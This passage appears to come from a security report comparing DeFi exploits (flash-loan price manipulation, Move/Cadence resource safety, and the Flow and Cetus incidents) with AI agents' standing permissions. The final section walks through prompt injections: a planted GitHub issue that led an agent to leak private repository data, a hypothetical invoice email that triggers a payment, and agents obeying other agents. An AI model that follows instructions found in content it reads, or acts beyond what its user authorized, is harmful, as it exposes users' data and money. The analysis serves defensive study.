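Qin and colleagues disagree and call flash loans "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks". Chainlink, which sells price data to contracts, agrees in *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi* that the loans have proper uses. It sees the problem as services that depend on one central price feed or one thinly traded exchange. Chainlink would profit if those services bought better data, but the second bZx attack supports its argument. A rich attacker could have bought the same tokens with their own money and received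 the same oversized loan. The Hydration attacker forged a price, so they did not need to buy anything to move it.

Atomic transactions also contribute to these failures. Qin and colleagues compare an atomic transaction to a lock on every market it uses, because nobody else can trade there until it ends. Normally, other traders quickly exploit a distorted price, which pushes it back towards its usual level. They can't do this during the transaction, whether or not the attacker's money is borrowed.

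Removing the need for capital is still a large effect. The second bZx attacker borrowed 7,500 ether, worth about $2.1 million at the time. Without flash loans, only somebody with access to a similar amount could have tried this, and they would have risked their own money if they had traded in separate transactions. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven attacks that used flash loans between October 2020 and April 2022, with total losses of $647 million. That figure is uncertain because it includes $200 million for an attack on PancakeBunny that Zhou and colleagues describe as yielding $45 million in profit. The same paper describes two other attacks in which flash loans helped to exploit quite different faults, which were reentrancy at Grim Finance and a flaw that allowed double claims at Popsicle Finance.

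The variety of faults suggests that flash loans amplify attacks rather than cause them. Removing flash loans would make many attacks rarer but would leave the faults in place. With flash loans available, designers can no longer safely assume that a borrower is too poor to move a price.

### What the defences cost

A lending contract can use an average price over a period instead of the latest price. If the pool's price is $2,000 for 29 minutes and $8,000 for one minute, the 30-minute average is $2,200. A distortion that begins and ends within one transaction lasts no time, so it doesn't affect a time-weighted average.

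However, the average also responds slowly to real changes. If the market price falls from $2,000 to $1,000 and stays there, the 30-minute average is still about $1,667 after ten minutes, and borrowers can get loans against overvalued collateral. Wu and colleagues classify reliance on outdated prices as a separate weakness, since an attacker can exploit the gap without manipulating anything. Two contracts that average over different periods will also calculate different prices for the same asset, which makes them harder to combine.

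Using several price sources helps only if the same person cannot move most of them. bZx used two, and the attacker moved both. If bZx had added a third source that still showed the market rate of 268 sUSD per ether and taken the median, it would still have got a price of about 108. A rule that stopped lending when the sources disagreed would have worked better here, but it would also stop honest borrowers whenever markets moved quickly.

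Contracts that use outside price services avoid the problem of small pools but depend on the security of those services. In July 2026, an attacker stole $23.75 million from Ostium, a trading platform, after compromising the systems that supplied its prices. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker made false prices look valid and profited by rapidly opening and closing large positions. Traders' collateral was not directly affected because it was held in separate contracts.

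Caps do not depend on a correct price, so Hydration's withdrawal limit worked even though its price was wrong by an enormous factor. A limit on how much one update can change a price would probably have rejected the $2 billion figure, although it would also leave the price out of date in a real crash. Contracts can also cap the price they pay in their own trades, which would have stopped bZx from paying three times the usual rate on February 15.

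The cap is hard to set because one low enough to prevent large thefts also blocks large honest transactions. Caps also make a contract less dependable for others to build on. If another contract reaches the limit while withdrawing money partway through a transaction, the whole transaction may fail.

Pauses have often come too late. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of the victims in their data could pause their contracts in an emergency. Of these, 51 paused within 48 hours, 25 within six hours and only one within the first hour. An attack like the second one on bZx is over in a single transaction, so a person who pauses the contract can only prevent further thefts or trap money that has not yet left.

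In 56% of the attacks, the attacker put their own contract on the blockchain before using it, which gave defenders an earlier chance to notice it. When the attack exploited a fault in a service's design, they had about an hour on average. Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool at the time that could analyse such contracts fast enough to stop the attack.

A pause also affects borrowers who want to repay, contracts that need a response from the service, and anyone else who depends on it. After its pause, Hydration planned to restore services in stages with lower limits, according to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages*. Somebody must also hold the power to pause, and the other contracts depend on that person not to misuse it.

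A whitelist is the defence that restricts composability most directly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it for contracts that cannot check the code they call. The contract deals only with approved services. This keeps out strangers' contracts, but developers of a new service have to ask for permission and wait for a review. The list also has to stay accurate as the approved services change, and an attacker can get in through a service that is already on it, as happened in the Furucombo theft.

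## What do resource-oriented languages guarantee, and where has the guarantee failed?

A reentrancy lock, a price cap or a whitelist protects a contract only if its author remembers to add it. Resource-oriented languages build in one protection, which stops a program from copying an asset or losing it by accident. The best known is Move, which engineers at a Facebook subsidiary created for Libra, a planned payment network that the company later abandoned. Two blockchains, Aptos and Sui, now run their own versions of Move, and a third, Flow, uses a similar language called Cadence.

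The guarantee is useful, but it covers only the asset as an object, not the number stored inside it or who may call the function that creates it. In December 2025 the guarantee itself failed on Flow because of faults in the software that enforces it.

### Linear types

Most programming languages let a program copy or discard any value. This is a problem when the value stands for coins, because copying it creates money and discarding it destroys money.

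A linear type is a type whose values a program must use exactly once. Suppose a function receives a coin of a linear type. If the code gives the coin to Alice and then to Bob, the second step is an error, because the function no longer has the coin. If the function ends without giving the coin to anyone, that is an error too. A compiler can find both errors before the program runs.

The idea comes from linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987 and explained with an example about money. Language designers later used it mainly to manage memory. The programming language Rust has a weaker version, called affine types, in which a program may use a value at most once and so can drop it silently. In *Resources* (2020), the main formal study of Move's assets, Blackshear, Dill and colleagues argue that money needs the stricter linear rule.

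### Move's rules

A Move program consists of modules, which play the role of contracts. A module can define a resource type, such as a coin, and the functions that work with it. Any code can hold a coin and pass it on, but only the coin's own module can create it, destroy it or change its value directly.

Aptos Labs' *The Move on Aptos Book* explains how programmers set these rules through "abilities". A type can have the ability to be copied, dropped or kept in permanent storage. A coin normally has the storage ability but not the other two. If a type has no abilities, its values can only pass from one piece of code to another, and some code has to use them up before the transaction ends.

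Programs can also lose a value without explicitly deleting it. Move rejects code that overwrites a variable holding a coin, because that would destroy the old coin. It also rejects a function that returns while one of its variables still holds a coin. An error halfway through a transaction can't lose a coin either, because transactions are atomic.

Move applies these checks to bytecode, the low-level code that the blockchain stores and runs. If the checks ran only in the compiler, an attacker could bypass them by writing bytecode by hand. Blackshear and colleagues see bytecode checking as Move's main advantage over languages that have linear types but compile to ordinary Ethereum bytecode.

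Aptos has since loosened the rule that only the module defining a type can create and destroy its values. From version 2.4 of its language, the type's author can allow other modules to do so. This is off by default, so a coin keeps its protection unless its author removes it.

### A savings bank in three languages

Blackshear and colleagues wrote the same small savings bank in Solidity, Scilla and Move. Customers deposit money, receive a bank credit for the same amount, and can later exchange the credit for the money. Nobody may withdraw another customer's deposit. Solidity represents normal practice on Ethereum, while Scilla is a newer language designed to avoid Solidity's mistakes.

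In the Solidity bank, a credit is a number in a table. When a customer pays in ether, the bank's code adds the amount to the customer's row, but nothing in the language connects the payment with the addition. A programmer who forgets the addition takes the customer's money, and one who makes it twice lets the customer withdraw other people's. The withdrawal function pays the customer before it sets the row to zero, which is the order that exposed The DAO. (The example uses Solidity's "transfer" command, so the gas limit would normally have stopped that particular theft.)

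Scilla also keeps credits in a table, but a contract receives money only if it runs an "accept" command. If the code records a credit in two branches and accepts the money in only one, a customer can get a credit for money that the contract never took. Scilla makes a contract update its records before it sends any message, which prevents the problem with withdrawals. However, if a programmer writes "emit" instead of "send", the contract issues a notice for outside software instead of making the payment, and the money is permanently lost. Scilla programmers have made this mistake, although a separate tool can look for it.

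In the Move bank, the deposit function takes a coin and returns a credit, and the withdrawal function takes a credit and returns a coin. A deposit function that lost the coin would fail Move's checks. A withdrawal destroys the credit, so the customer can't use it again. Because the withdrawal function returns the coin as its result, the bank never has to call the customer's code to pay.

| | Solidity | Scilla | Move |
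|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit | Number in the bank's table | Number in the bank's table | Object the customer holds |
| How money arrives | Automatically, with the call | If the contract accepts it | As an input to the function |
| How money leaves | Through a call to the recipient | In a message after the updates | As the function's result |
| A mistake the language allows | Paying before updating the table | Emitting a payment instead of sending it | Writing the wrong amount in the credit |

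### The resource safety theorem

Blackshear and colleagues prove a result that they compare to the conservation of mass. They give every resource a unique tag when a module creates it, and then show that the following holds for any run of a program:

resources at the end = resources at the start + resources created − resources destroyed

Only the module that defines a resource type can create or destroy resources of that type, so no other code can change the total number.

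The theorem applies to the number of resources, not the values stored in them, so a coin worth 5 and a coin worth 500 each count as one resource. If the bank's deposit function wrote 7 in every credit, whatever the customer had paid, it would still satisfy the theorem. To conserve money as well, the coin module has to do its arithmetic correctly. For example, splitting a coin worth 10 must give two coins whose values add up to 10. A reviewer can check this by reading the coin module alone, because other code can change a coin's value only through that module's functions.

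The proof also covers a simplified version of Move, with a single transaction, no function calls, and an interpreter that stops whenever a program tries to copy or discard a resource. The real system can skip those run-time checks because a verifier inspects the bytecode beforehand, but Blackshear and colleagues left a formal treatment of the verifier to later work.

Another assumption is that the program starts from a well-formed state, in which no ordinary value contains a resource. Programs are allowed to copy ordinary values, so copying one that contained a resource would also copy the asset. The Flow attacker later broke the corresponding condition in Cadence.

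### A credit that Alice can hand to Bob

Suppose Alice wants Bob to collect the money she deposited. In the Solidity and Scilla banks, only Alice's address can withdraw from Alice's row, so the bank's author would have to add a function that lets Bob withdraw it. In Move, Alice gives Bob the credit, and he can withdraw whenever he likes without any change to the bank. Bob could also put the credit inside another resource that releases it only after a certain date.

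Blackshear and colleagues describe the table as an access control list and the credit as a linear capability. The credit works like the capabilities in Hardy's remedy, so the bank doesn't need to check who presents it. "Linear" means that nobody can copy the capability, so Alice no longer has it once she gives it to Bob.

This avoids the leftover permission of a token approval. If Alice has 100 coins and wants to lend 10, she can split off 10 and hand them to the lending module. A fault in that module can't affect the other 90, because the module never had authority over them. But Alice gives up the 10 coins before anyone borrows them, and she can't cancel the arrangement unless the module offers a way to get them back.

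Issuers lose some control too. The standard coin module on Aptos lets an issuer freeze the coins in a user's account. In *Move Fast & Break Things, Part 1*, Jazzy and Verma kept coins in a container of their own design and could still transfer them after a freeze, because the freeze applied only to the standard container and users didn't have to keep their coins there. They point out that freezing is an important regulatory measure for tokens tied to the dollar.

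### A receipt for flash loans

A type with no abilities can serve as a receipt for a debt. On Sui, a flash loan can work as follows:

1. The borrower's code requests 100 coins. The lending module returns the coins and a receipt for a debt of 101, which includes a fee.
2. The borrower's code uses the coins. It can't copy, store or discard the receipt.
3. The borrower's code passes 101 coins and the receipt to the module's repayment function, which checks the amount and destroys the receipt.

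Only the repayment function can destroy the receipt, so the borrower has to call it. If the receipt is left over at the end, the transaction fails and the loan never takes effect. Move programmers call this kind of value a "hot potato".

A lender that uses a receipt gives the borrower the coins without running the borrower's code partway through its own operation, which Ethereum lenders usually have to do. The receipt guarantees only that the repayment function runs. The lender's programmer still has to write a correct check on the amount repaid, and the borrower can still use the coins to distort a price before repaying them.

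### Cadence and Nomos

Cadence also has resources, and its tokens are objects in the owner's account instead of rows in a shared table. Flow's *Cadence* (2026), a guide for developers, explains how owners can limit what others do with their tokens. An owner can publish a capability that gives access only to a token vault's deposit function. To withdraw, a program needs a reference with an extra right, which Cadence calls an entitlement, and the type checker rejects code that tries to withdraw without it. This is attenuation, since outsiders receive less authority over the vault than its owner has.

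Nomos is a research language that uses session types, which specify the messages a contract accepts and their order. An auction's type could allow bids until the auction closes and let losing bidders collect their money only afterwards. The compiler would then reject code that broke this order. Blackshear and colleagues say Nomos provides stronger checks than other source languages with linear types, but object that its designers did not consider how to enforce the types on the code a blockchain actually runs.

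### Do resource types prevent reentrancy?

Developers often say that these languages rule out reentrancy, but they give different reasons. Flow promises "No reentrancy by construction" in Cadence and attributes much of this to the way resources move. *Aptos Overview*, Aave's guide to the Aptos version of its lending service, attributes it to static dispatch, which means that the target of every call is fixed before the program runs. For Move, static dispatch is a much more accurate explanation than the way resources move.

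Flow's example is a withdrawal function that reduces a vault's balance before returning the withdrawn tokens. Flow argues that this order prevents any nested call from reading the old balance. The order follows checks-effects-interactions, a rule that Solidity programmers already use. The balance is an ordinary number inside a resource, so the resource rules wouldn't stop a programmer from calling other code before reducing it.

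The same guide includes a transfer that deposits tokens through a receiver in the recipient's account. The transaction specifies only the receiver's interface, so the code that runs depends on what the recipient put there. Flow's promise therefore looks too strong, although returning tokens as a function's result makes the safe order easier to follow.

Resource types prevent one form of reentrancy. In the Move bank, a nested withdrawal would need a second credit, because the outer withdrawal has already consumed the first. This protects any claim that exists as a resource, but not the totals, prices and other ordinary numbers a module stores.

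Aptos' *Dispatchable Token Standard*, a proposal to let tokens run custom code, gives an example. A lending module reads its total supply into a temporary variable, calls another module, adds a new amount and saves the result. Suppose the total is 100 and the new amount is 10. If the other module could call back and raise the total to 150, the original call would still save 110, losing the increase of 50 without breaking any of Move's rules about resources.

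Early Move prevented reentrancy with a separate rule about calls. Each module has to name the modules it uses when its author publishes it, and these links can't form a circle. If a lending module uses module B, then B can't use the lending module, either directly or through other modules, so a call to B can't lead back into the lending module. Jazzy and Verma tested this by writing two modules that called each other, and Move's tools rejected them.

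The language's original designers, Blackshear, Cheng and colleagues, treated the two features separately. *Move* presents resources as a way to represent assets and lists "no dynamic dispatch" among the choices that make programs easier to verify. They blame dynamic dispatch, in which a program determines the target of a call only while it is running, for Ethereum's reentrancy faults. Sui's version of Move still has no dynamic dispatch, according to OpenZeppelin's *Critical Bug Patterns in Sui Move*, so the claim about reentrancy is stronger there than on Aptos.

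### What Aptos added with dynamic calls

Aptos introduced dynamic dispatch because the old rule was too restrictive for token issuers. Some issuers might want to charge a fee on every transfer or allow transfers only to approved addresses. The module that handled all tokens couldn't refer to issuer code that hadn't been written yet, so Aptos let it look up an issuer's function at run time. Token standards on Ethereum offered similar hooks, and an attacker had used one against Lendf.Me.

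Aptos added a run-time check to make up for the lost guarantee. Once a call has left a module, no other call may enter that module until the first one returns. An issuer's withdrawal function would often need to call functions in the standard token module, and this would have counted as reentry. Aptos therefore put the new entry point in a separate module.

Version 2.2 of the language added function values, which are functions that a program can store and pass around like data. The announcement of *AIP-112*, the proposal behind them, says that a DeFi service could use them to register new assets together with custom code for each. A complete ban on reentrancy would have blocked many ordinary uses of function values. For example, when a program asks a collection module to find the first item that meets a condition, the collection module has to call the program's own code to test each item,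 which counts as reentering the program's module.

Aptos therefore allows this kind of reentry by default but locks the reentered module's resources during the reentry. If the nested code tries to use them, the transaction fails. Developers can also mark a function with a stronger module lock, which Aptos Labs says blocks calls that reenter any module.

Dedaub's *Reentrancy in Aptos Move* describes gaps in both protections. The default lock doesn't cover data that a different module holds. For example, a bank might keep its balances in a separate storage module. If it checks a balance and runs a callback before subtracting the withdrawal, the callback can start another withdrawal that passes the same check. Dedaub considers this design uncommon.

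The stronger lock protects only against calls from another module. In Dedaub's example, two reward functions in one module rely on the same record of who won. Both have the lock, but the winner can still register one as the callback for the other and collect both rewards. For cases like this, Dedaub recommends the checks-effects-interactions pattern.

| Kind of call on Aptos | Protection | What it leaves open |
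|---|---|---|
| Target fixed at publication | Modules can't form a circle | No route back into the calling module |
| Custom token code | No reentry into a module already in use | No reentry that Dedaub could find |
| Function value, default | The reentered module's own resources are locked | Data that other modules hold |
| Function value with module lock | No reentry from another module | A callback within the same module |

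Function values also made contracts harder to verify. The Move Prover checks code against conditions that the code's author has written down. It used to look up the conditions for each function a program called, but it can't do this when the function isn't known in advance.

*Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (Grieskamp, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the prover so that programmers can state conditions for a function they haven't seen. Its example is a trading pool with a replaceable pricing function. The function must never fail, never pay out more than the pool holds, never pay less for a larger sale, and never reduce the product of the two balances. The prover checks these conditions when a programmer creates a pool with a particular function, and it can then rely on them when it checks the code for trades. It rejected a function that charged a fee,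 because that function could fail.

This lets programmers write down the sort of assumption that the Uniswap exchange's author could not express in an interface. It worked on small examples, some of which needed a one- or two-line hint. For harder conditions, Grieskamp and colleagues expect programmers to write substantial parts of the proof themselves or accept some assumptions without proof.

Aptos' *Function Value Reflection in Move* proposes making Aptos even more dynamic by letting programs build a function value from a name supplied in a transaction. The type would still have to match, but a reviewer would know less about which functions might run.

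### Flow

On the night of December 26, 2025, Pacific time, an attacker duplicated tokens on Flow, which Cadence's resource types should have made impossible. Flow's post-mortem (2026) traces this to type confusion in the runtime, the software that executes Cadence programs. The runtime treated the same value as ordinary data at one point and as a protected asset at another. Programs may copy ordinary data, so copying the value also copied the asset inside it.

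Three checks were missing or incomplete:

- **Incoming data.** When a user sent data with a transaction, the runtime didn't fully check the contents of attachments, a feature for adding fields to an existing value. Parts of an attachment could therefore have a different type from the one declared.
- **Built-in types.** Later checks would normally have caught a mislabelled value, but they skipped the language's built-in types. Most of these can come only from the runtime itself, but users could create a few of them.
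- **New contracts.** A contract can receive values when somebody deploys it. The runtime checked what each value really was, but not whether the deploying code had declared it as the same type. The deploying code could therefore copy a value as data, and the new contract would receive it as a usable asset.

According to Flow, the first fault would have been harmless on its own, because later checks would have rejected the mislabelled value. The attacker combined all three faults, using more than 40 contracts.

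The attacker obtained small amounts of 13 tokens and doubled them 42 times. For FLOW, the network's own token, the reported total fits a starting amount of 0.02:

0.02 × 2⁴² = 87,960,930,222.08

These 87.96 billion counterfeit tokens did not trigger the standard checks on total supply. The recorded supply changes when a token contract mints new tokens, but the attacker had copied existing ones without using the minting code. The checks relied on the resource rules to guarantee that tokens had no other source, and that guarantee had failed. Adding up the tokens in every account would have revealed the extra tokens.

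The attacker was sending the first counterfeits to exchanges within seven minutes of making the first copy. Flow got its first warning almost two hours later, at 1:30 a.m., from unusual token movements that at first looked much like a large holder selling. Validators, who run Flow's computers, halted the network at 5:23 a.m., just under six hours after the attacker deployed the first contract.

The attacker extracted about $3.9 million by moving assets to other blockchains. That was a tiny part of the counterfeits' face value, because 98.7% of the false FLOW never left the attacker's accounts and several exchanges froze what they received. Flow says the attacker did not access existing user balances, but many users had received counterfeits through ordinary trades, and the network restricted 1,060 accounts when it restarted. Validators gave a council temporary power to remove counterfeit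 tokens from accounts and destroy them. As after the attack on The DAO, recovery depended on people who could override the normal rules of ownership.

Contract authors could hardly have prevented this by reviewing their own code, just as they could hardly have prevented the Vyper compiler's faulty locks. Flow has since repaired all three checks and added tests for the attack. Its guide to Cadence, published about three months later, still says that "Assets Cannot Exist in Two Places" because the compiler rejects duplication. The compiler does reject it, but this attack succeeded in the runtime.

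### Cetus

The largest DeFi theft of 2025 took place on a Move blockchain and exploited an arithmetic error, while the resource rules held. On May 22, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, according to BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026).

Depositors in a Cetus pool could choose how large a position they wanted, and the contract calculated how many tokens they owed. Part of this calculation shifted a binary number 64 places to the left, which multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. If the result is too long for the available space, the computer drops the leading digits. Similarly, a decimal display with room for four digits would show the result of 1,003 × 10 as 0030 instead of 10,030.

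Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication produces a number that is too large, but not when a left shift does. Cetus's code therefore had its own check, but with the wrong limit. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack* explains that the number had to be below 2¹⁹² to fit in 256 bits after the shift. The check accepted anything up to 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², which is nearly every 256-bit number. The attacker requested an enormous position, and the shift dropped the leading digits, so the contract charged a single unit of the token. The attacker could then withdraw real tokens against that position.

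Every token in this theft moved as Move's rules allow, but the contract had recorded a claim far too large for the payment, like the savings bank that writes 7 in every credit. Jazzy and Verma had noticed that left shifts can overflow silently. They judged this "not a critical issue" because programmers use left shifts less often than ordinary arithmetic, but a lot of money can depend on an operation that is rarely used.

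Cetus had paid for several audits. In early 2023, the security firm OtterSec found a similar missing check in the Aptos version, and the developers fixed it. They introduced the faulty limit when they moved the code to Sui a few months later. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version but missed the error. The audit report *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025) listed only three minor findings about six weeks before the theft. Dedaub suggests that the arithmetic library may have been outside the scope of that review.

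Cetus attributed the flaw to an open-source library. Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security* reports that the Sui team called it a bug in "a Cetus math library" and that about $162 million of the money was frozen on May 26.

### Nemo and exposed functions

Resource types don't determine who may call a function, either. In September 2025, an attacker exploited exposed functions at Nemo, another DeFi service on Sui. A function is exposed when outside code can call it even though its author meant it only for internal use, or when it doesn't check the caller.

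Aptos Labs' own coin example shows how little the type system helps here. Its minting function is open to every other module, with a comment that a real version would need some form of access control. Without that control, anyone could create any number of coins, and the type system would treat them all as genuine because the coin's own module created them. Aptos' *Move Security Guidelines* advise developers to make each function available only to the code that needs it.

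Functions can also expose authority through their return values. HackenProof's *Move Smart Contract Access Control* describes public functions that create a privileged capability and return it to any caller. Move still prevents the caller from copying or forging the capability, but the caller should never have received it.

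## Do agents misuse standing permissions in the same way?

An agent needs permission to read mail, search files or update customer records, and that permission often stays valid after the task, as a token approval does. Two cases from 2025 each show half of the approval problem. In May, researchers used a public bug report to steer an agent that could reach far more of its user's data than its task required. In August, a thief used permissions that hundreds of companies had given to a chat agent, without steering the agent. Agents' standing permissions can therefore be misused much as token approvals are. The important difference is that an agent may misuse its permissions because of something it reads, whereas an attacker needs a flaw in a contract's code to misuse the approvals it holds.

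### How agents hold authority

A language model chooses a tool call, but other software usually holds the credential that makes the call work. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may involve four separate parties: the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request.

The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed secret that a service gives to a customer's software. Anyone who has the key can use it. The service can't tell whether a request comes from the intended agent, a thief, or the same agent following an injected instruction.

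An access token can be narrower. Under OAuth, a common standard for connecting online services, an authorization server gets the user's consent and then issues a token to the application. The token usually expires, and its scopes list the kinds of action it allows. A longer-lasting refresh token lets the application get new access tokens without asking the user again. However, scopes tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which specifies neither the recipient nor the task, so an application given this scope to send one report can also send any other email to anyone.

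Organizations also run agents under service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. If several people's agents share an account, the logs record which account acted but not on whose behalf. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, and say the technology for this already exists.

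Tool servers often keep credentials of their own. In the late-2025 version of MCP, authorization is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine should take credentials "from the environment", meaning the settings a program receives when it starts (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Unless such a server adds its own limits, every call through it has the full power of the stored credential, however small the task.

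An agent's authority can also grow after the user has approved the agent. If a company approves an agent to read calendars and somebody later connects an email or payment tool, the agent can do much more, although nobody has changed its code. MetaSwap's users faced a similar risk because its developers could add adapters after the users had given their approvals.

Broad permissions are more convenient for agents too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when an operation needs them. But each request interrupts the user, so it also suggests that servers bundle related scopes. If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client asks for all those the server lists. When a client needs another scope, it should request its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent's permissions therefore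 tend to accumulate, even under the recommended procedure.

### Token passthrough

Suppose Alice's agent uses a tool server that looks up appointments in her company's calendar service. In token passthrough, the agent's software gives the tool server a token meant for the calendar service, and the tool server forwards it without checking which service it was issued for. The calendar service then can't reliably identify which program is making the request, so its limits on particular programs may not work and its logs may record the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through the tool server.

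A service that accepts forwarded tokens trusts the user's credential without knowing who is presenting it. A smart contract makes a similar mistake when it checks who signed the original transaction instead of who is calling it.

The current MCP specification forbids this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server to reject any token meant for another service. To call a further service, the server must get a separate token. However, the specification recommends but does not require short-lived access tokens, and binding a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

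The specification also has a rule about confused deputies, but it covers a narrower problem than Hardy's. It applies to proxies, which are tool servers that connect many client programs to an outside service under a single identity. Suppose Alice uses a proxy once and consents on the outside service's page, which leaves a record of her consent in her browser. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy and gets Alice to click a link. Because the request comes through the same proxy and her browser still holds the record, the outside service skips its consent page, and the attacker's client gets access to her account. To prevent this, the rule requires the proxy to get Alice's consent for each new client before it contacts the outside service.

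A protocol can fix this because the outside service lacked only a simple fact, which client was making the request. The rules against passthrough also stop one service's token from working at another. Neither measure helps when the right program presents the right token for something the user never requested.

### From an invoice summary to a payment

Surapani and colleagues illustrate that problem with a hypothetical path in six steps:

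1. A user authorizes an orchestrator, the lead agent, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an untrusted sender.
3. The text requests an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. This is where the limit is lost.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
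6. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it can't tell that a stranger's message led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had authorized.

The model makes its mistake at step 3, when it treats the message as an instruction. That mistake alone need not cost any money. The payment tool would have blocked the payment if the read-only limit had been passed to it with the request, in a form it could check. But the limit existed only in the user's original request, and the finance sub-agent had a credential that allowed payments.

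At step 6, the payment service is in the same position as the token contract was when Eve steered Alice's lending contract. It correctly checks the immediate caller, but that check doesn't establish whether someone else is steering the caller.

According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent differs from the classic confused deputy in three ways. Its decisions depend on its prompt and may vary from run to run. Its authority comes through a chain of people, organizations, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside an email, a document or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call.

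The second of these separates agents from Hardy's compiler but not from DeFi, where authority also passes through chains of separately written programs. The third matters most for the comparison with contracts. Hardy's customer had to run the compiler and name a file, and Eve had to call a function. The sender of the invoice email never has to call the agent, because the user calls it for a legitimate reason and the agent finds the email on its own.

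Agents can also confuse one another without an outside attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it for help. The second agent may comply, because developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions. In systems where agents can start other agents, the first agent may create the helper it needs.

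### GitHub, May 2025

On May 26, 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a real version of the first three steps, after which a single agent leaked private data itself instead of handing the request to a sub-agent. The agent was working with GitHub, a service where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected an agent to their GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The server works through the user's account, so the agent could read the private repositories as well as the public ones (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*).

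Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue". The researchers opened one that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

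The user had approved access to the whole account, and whoever wrote the issue steered the agent. The researchers had set up the account and the repositories themselves, so no real attacker was involved. They showed that the attack could work on a capable model of the time but did not report how often it succeeded, and newer models may respond differently.

The user also had a chance to stop it, because the application, Claude Desktop, asks for confirmation before each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop checking. That choice is a second standing permission, in addition to the credential that determines what the agent can reach. It removes the step where the user might have noticed what the agent was accessing.

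Invariant Labs stresses that the GitHub server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept this agent out of the private ones. The firm sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product. An agent under this rule can't do legitimate work that spans two repositories.

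In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower protection. Its MCP server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. This protects data that thieves value, but the scan would probably have missed what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like a password.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims of the Drift thefts. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites, and it belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it, and had connected Drift to the Salesforce account where it kept its customer support cases. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the theft.

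The thief stole Drift's OAuth tokens without tricking the chat agent. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, which connected Drift to its customers' other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, reports that they used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce itself had no vulnerability and answered the requests because the tokens were valid.

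At Cloudflare, the thief logged in on August 12 and spent parts of the next few days working out how the company stored its data. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. A tool for contacting the company probably didn't need to be able to export every support case at once.

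The customers had approved Drift's access to their accounts, and the thief used Drift's credentials directly rather than tricking Drift into misusing them. The case is therefore good evidence of the danger of standing permissions, but not evidence about prompt injection. The same theft could have happened to any ordinary program with the same tokens.

The OAuth tokens stolen from Drift worked from the thief's own computers. An approval to a contract can't be stolen in the same way, because a contract has no private key that someone could copy to use its permission elsewhere. An attacker has to make the contract itself move the approved crypto tokens.

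### How the credentials compare with token approvals

| | ERC-20 approval | Agents' credentials in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One kind of token, up to a set amount | A whole account or a large set of records, with no set amount |
| Expiry | None | Possible, but refresh tokens can renew access |
| Revocation | Only by the owner | By the customer, and for some credentials by the vendor or the connected service |
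| Visibility | Public on the blockchain | Spread across private systems |
| Possible damage | Exposed tokens of everyone who approved | Data of everyone who connected, plus any credentials in that data |

Each transferFrom call reduces the owner's balance, so even an unlimited approval exposes only the tokens the owner has. By contrast, reading a file doesn't use it up, and a copied file can't be frozen or sent back. When an agent can spend money, the loss is closer to a token theft. In May 2026, a Bankr crypto wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost about $150,000 to $180,000.

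Revocation worked better for Drift than it does for most approvals. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce, without waiting for each customer to act. After the Magic Eden theft, the owners had to cancel their own approvals. Central revocation was possible because one company managed all the customers' tokens, which is also why one intrusion exposed them all.

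Central revocation also didn't cover every credential. Customers who had connected other services to Drift with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves at each service. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts, and Google then cancelled those tokens. The first revocation came three days after the thief had copied Cloudflare's data, too late to prevent that theft.

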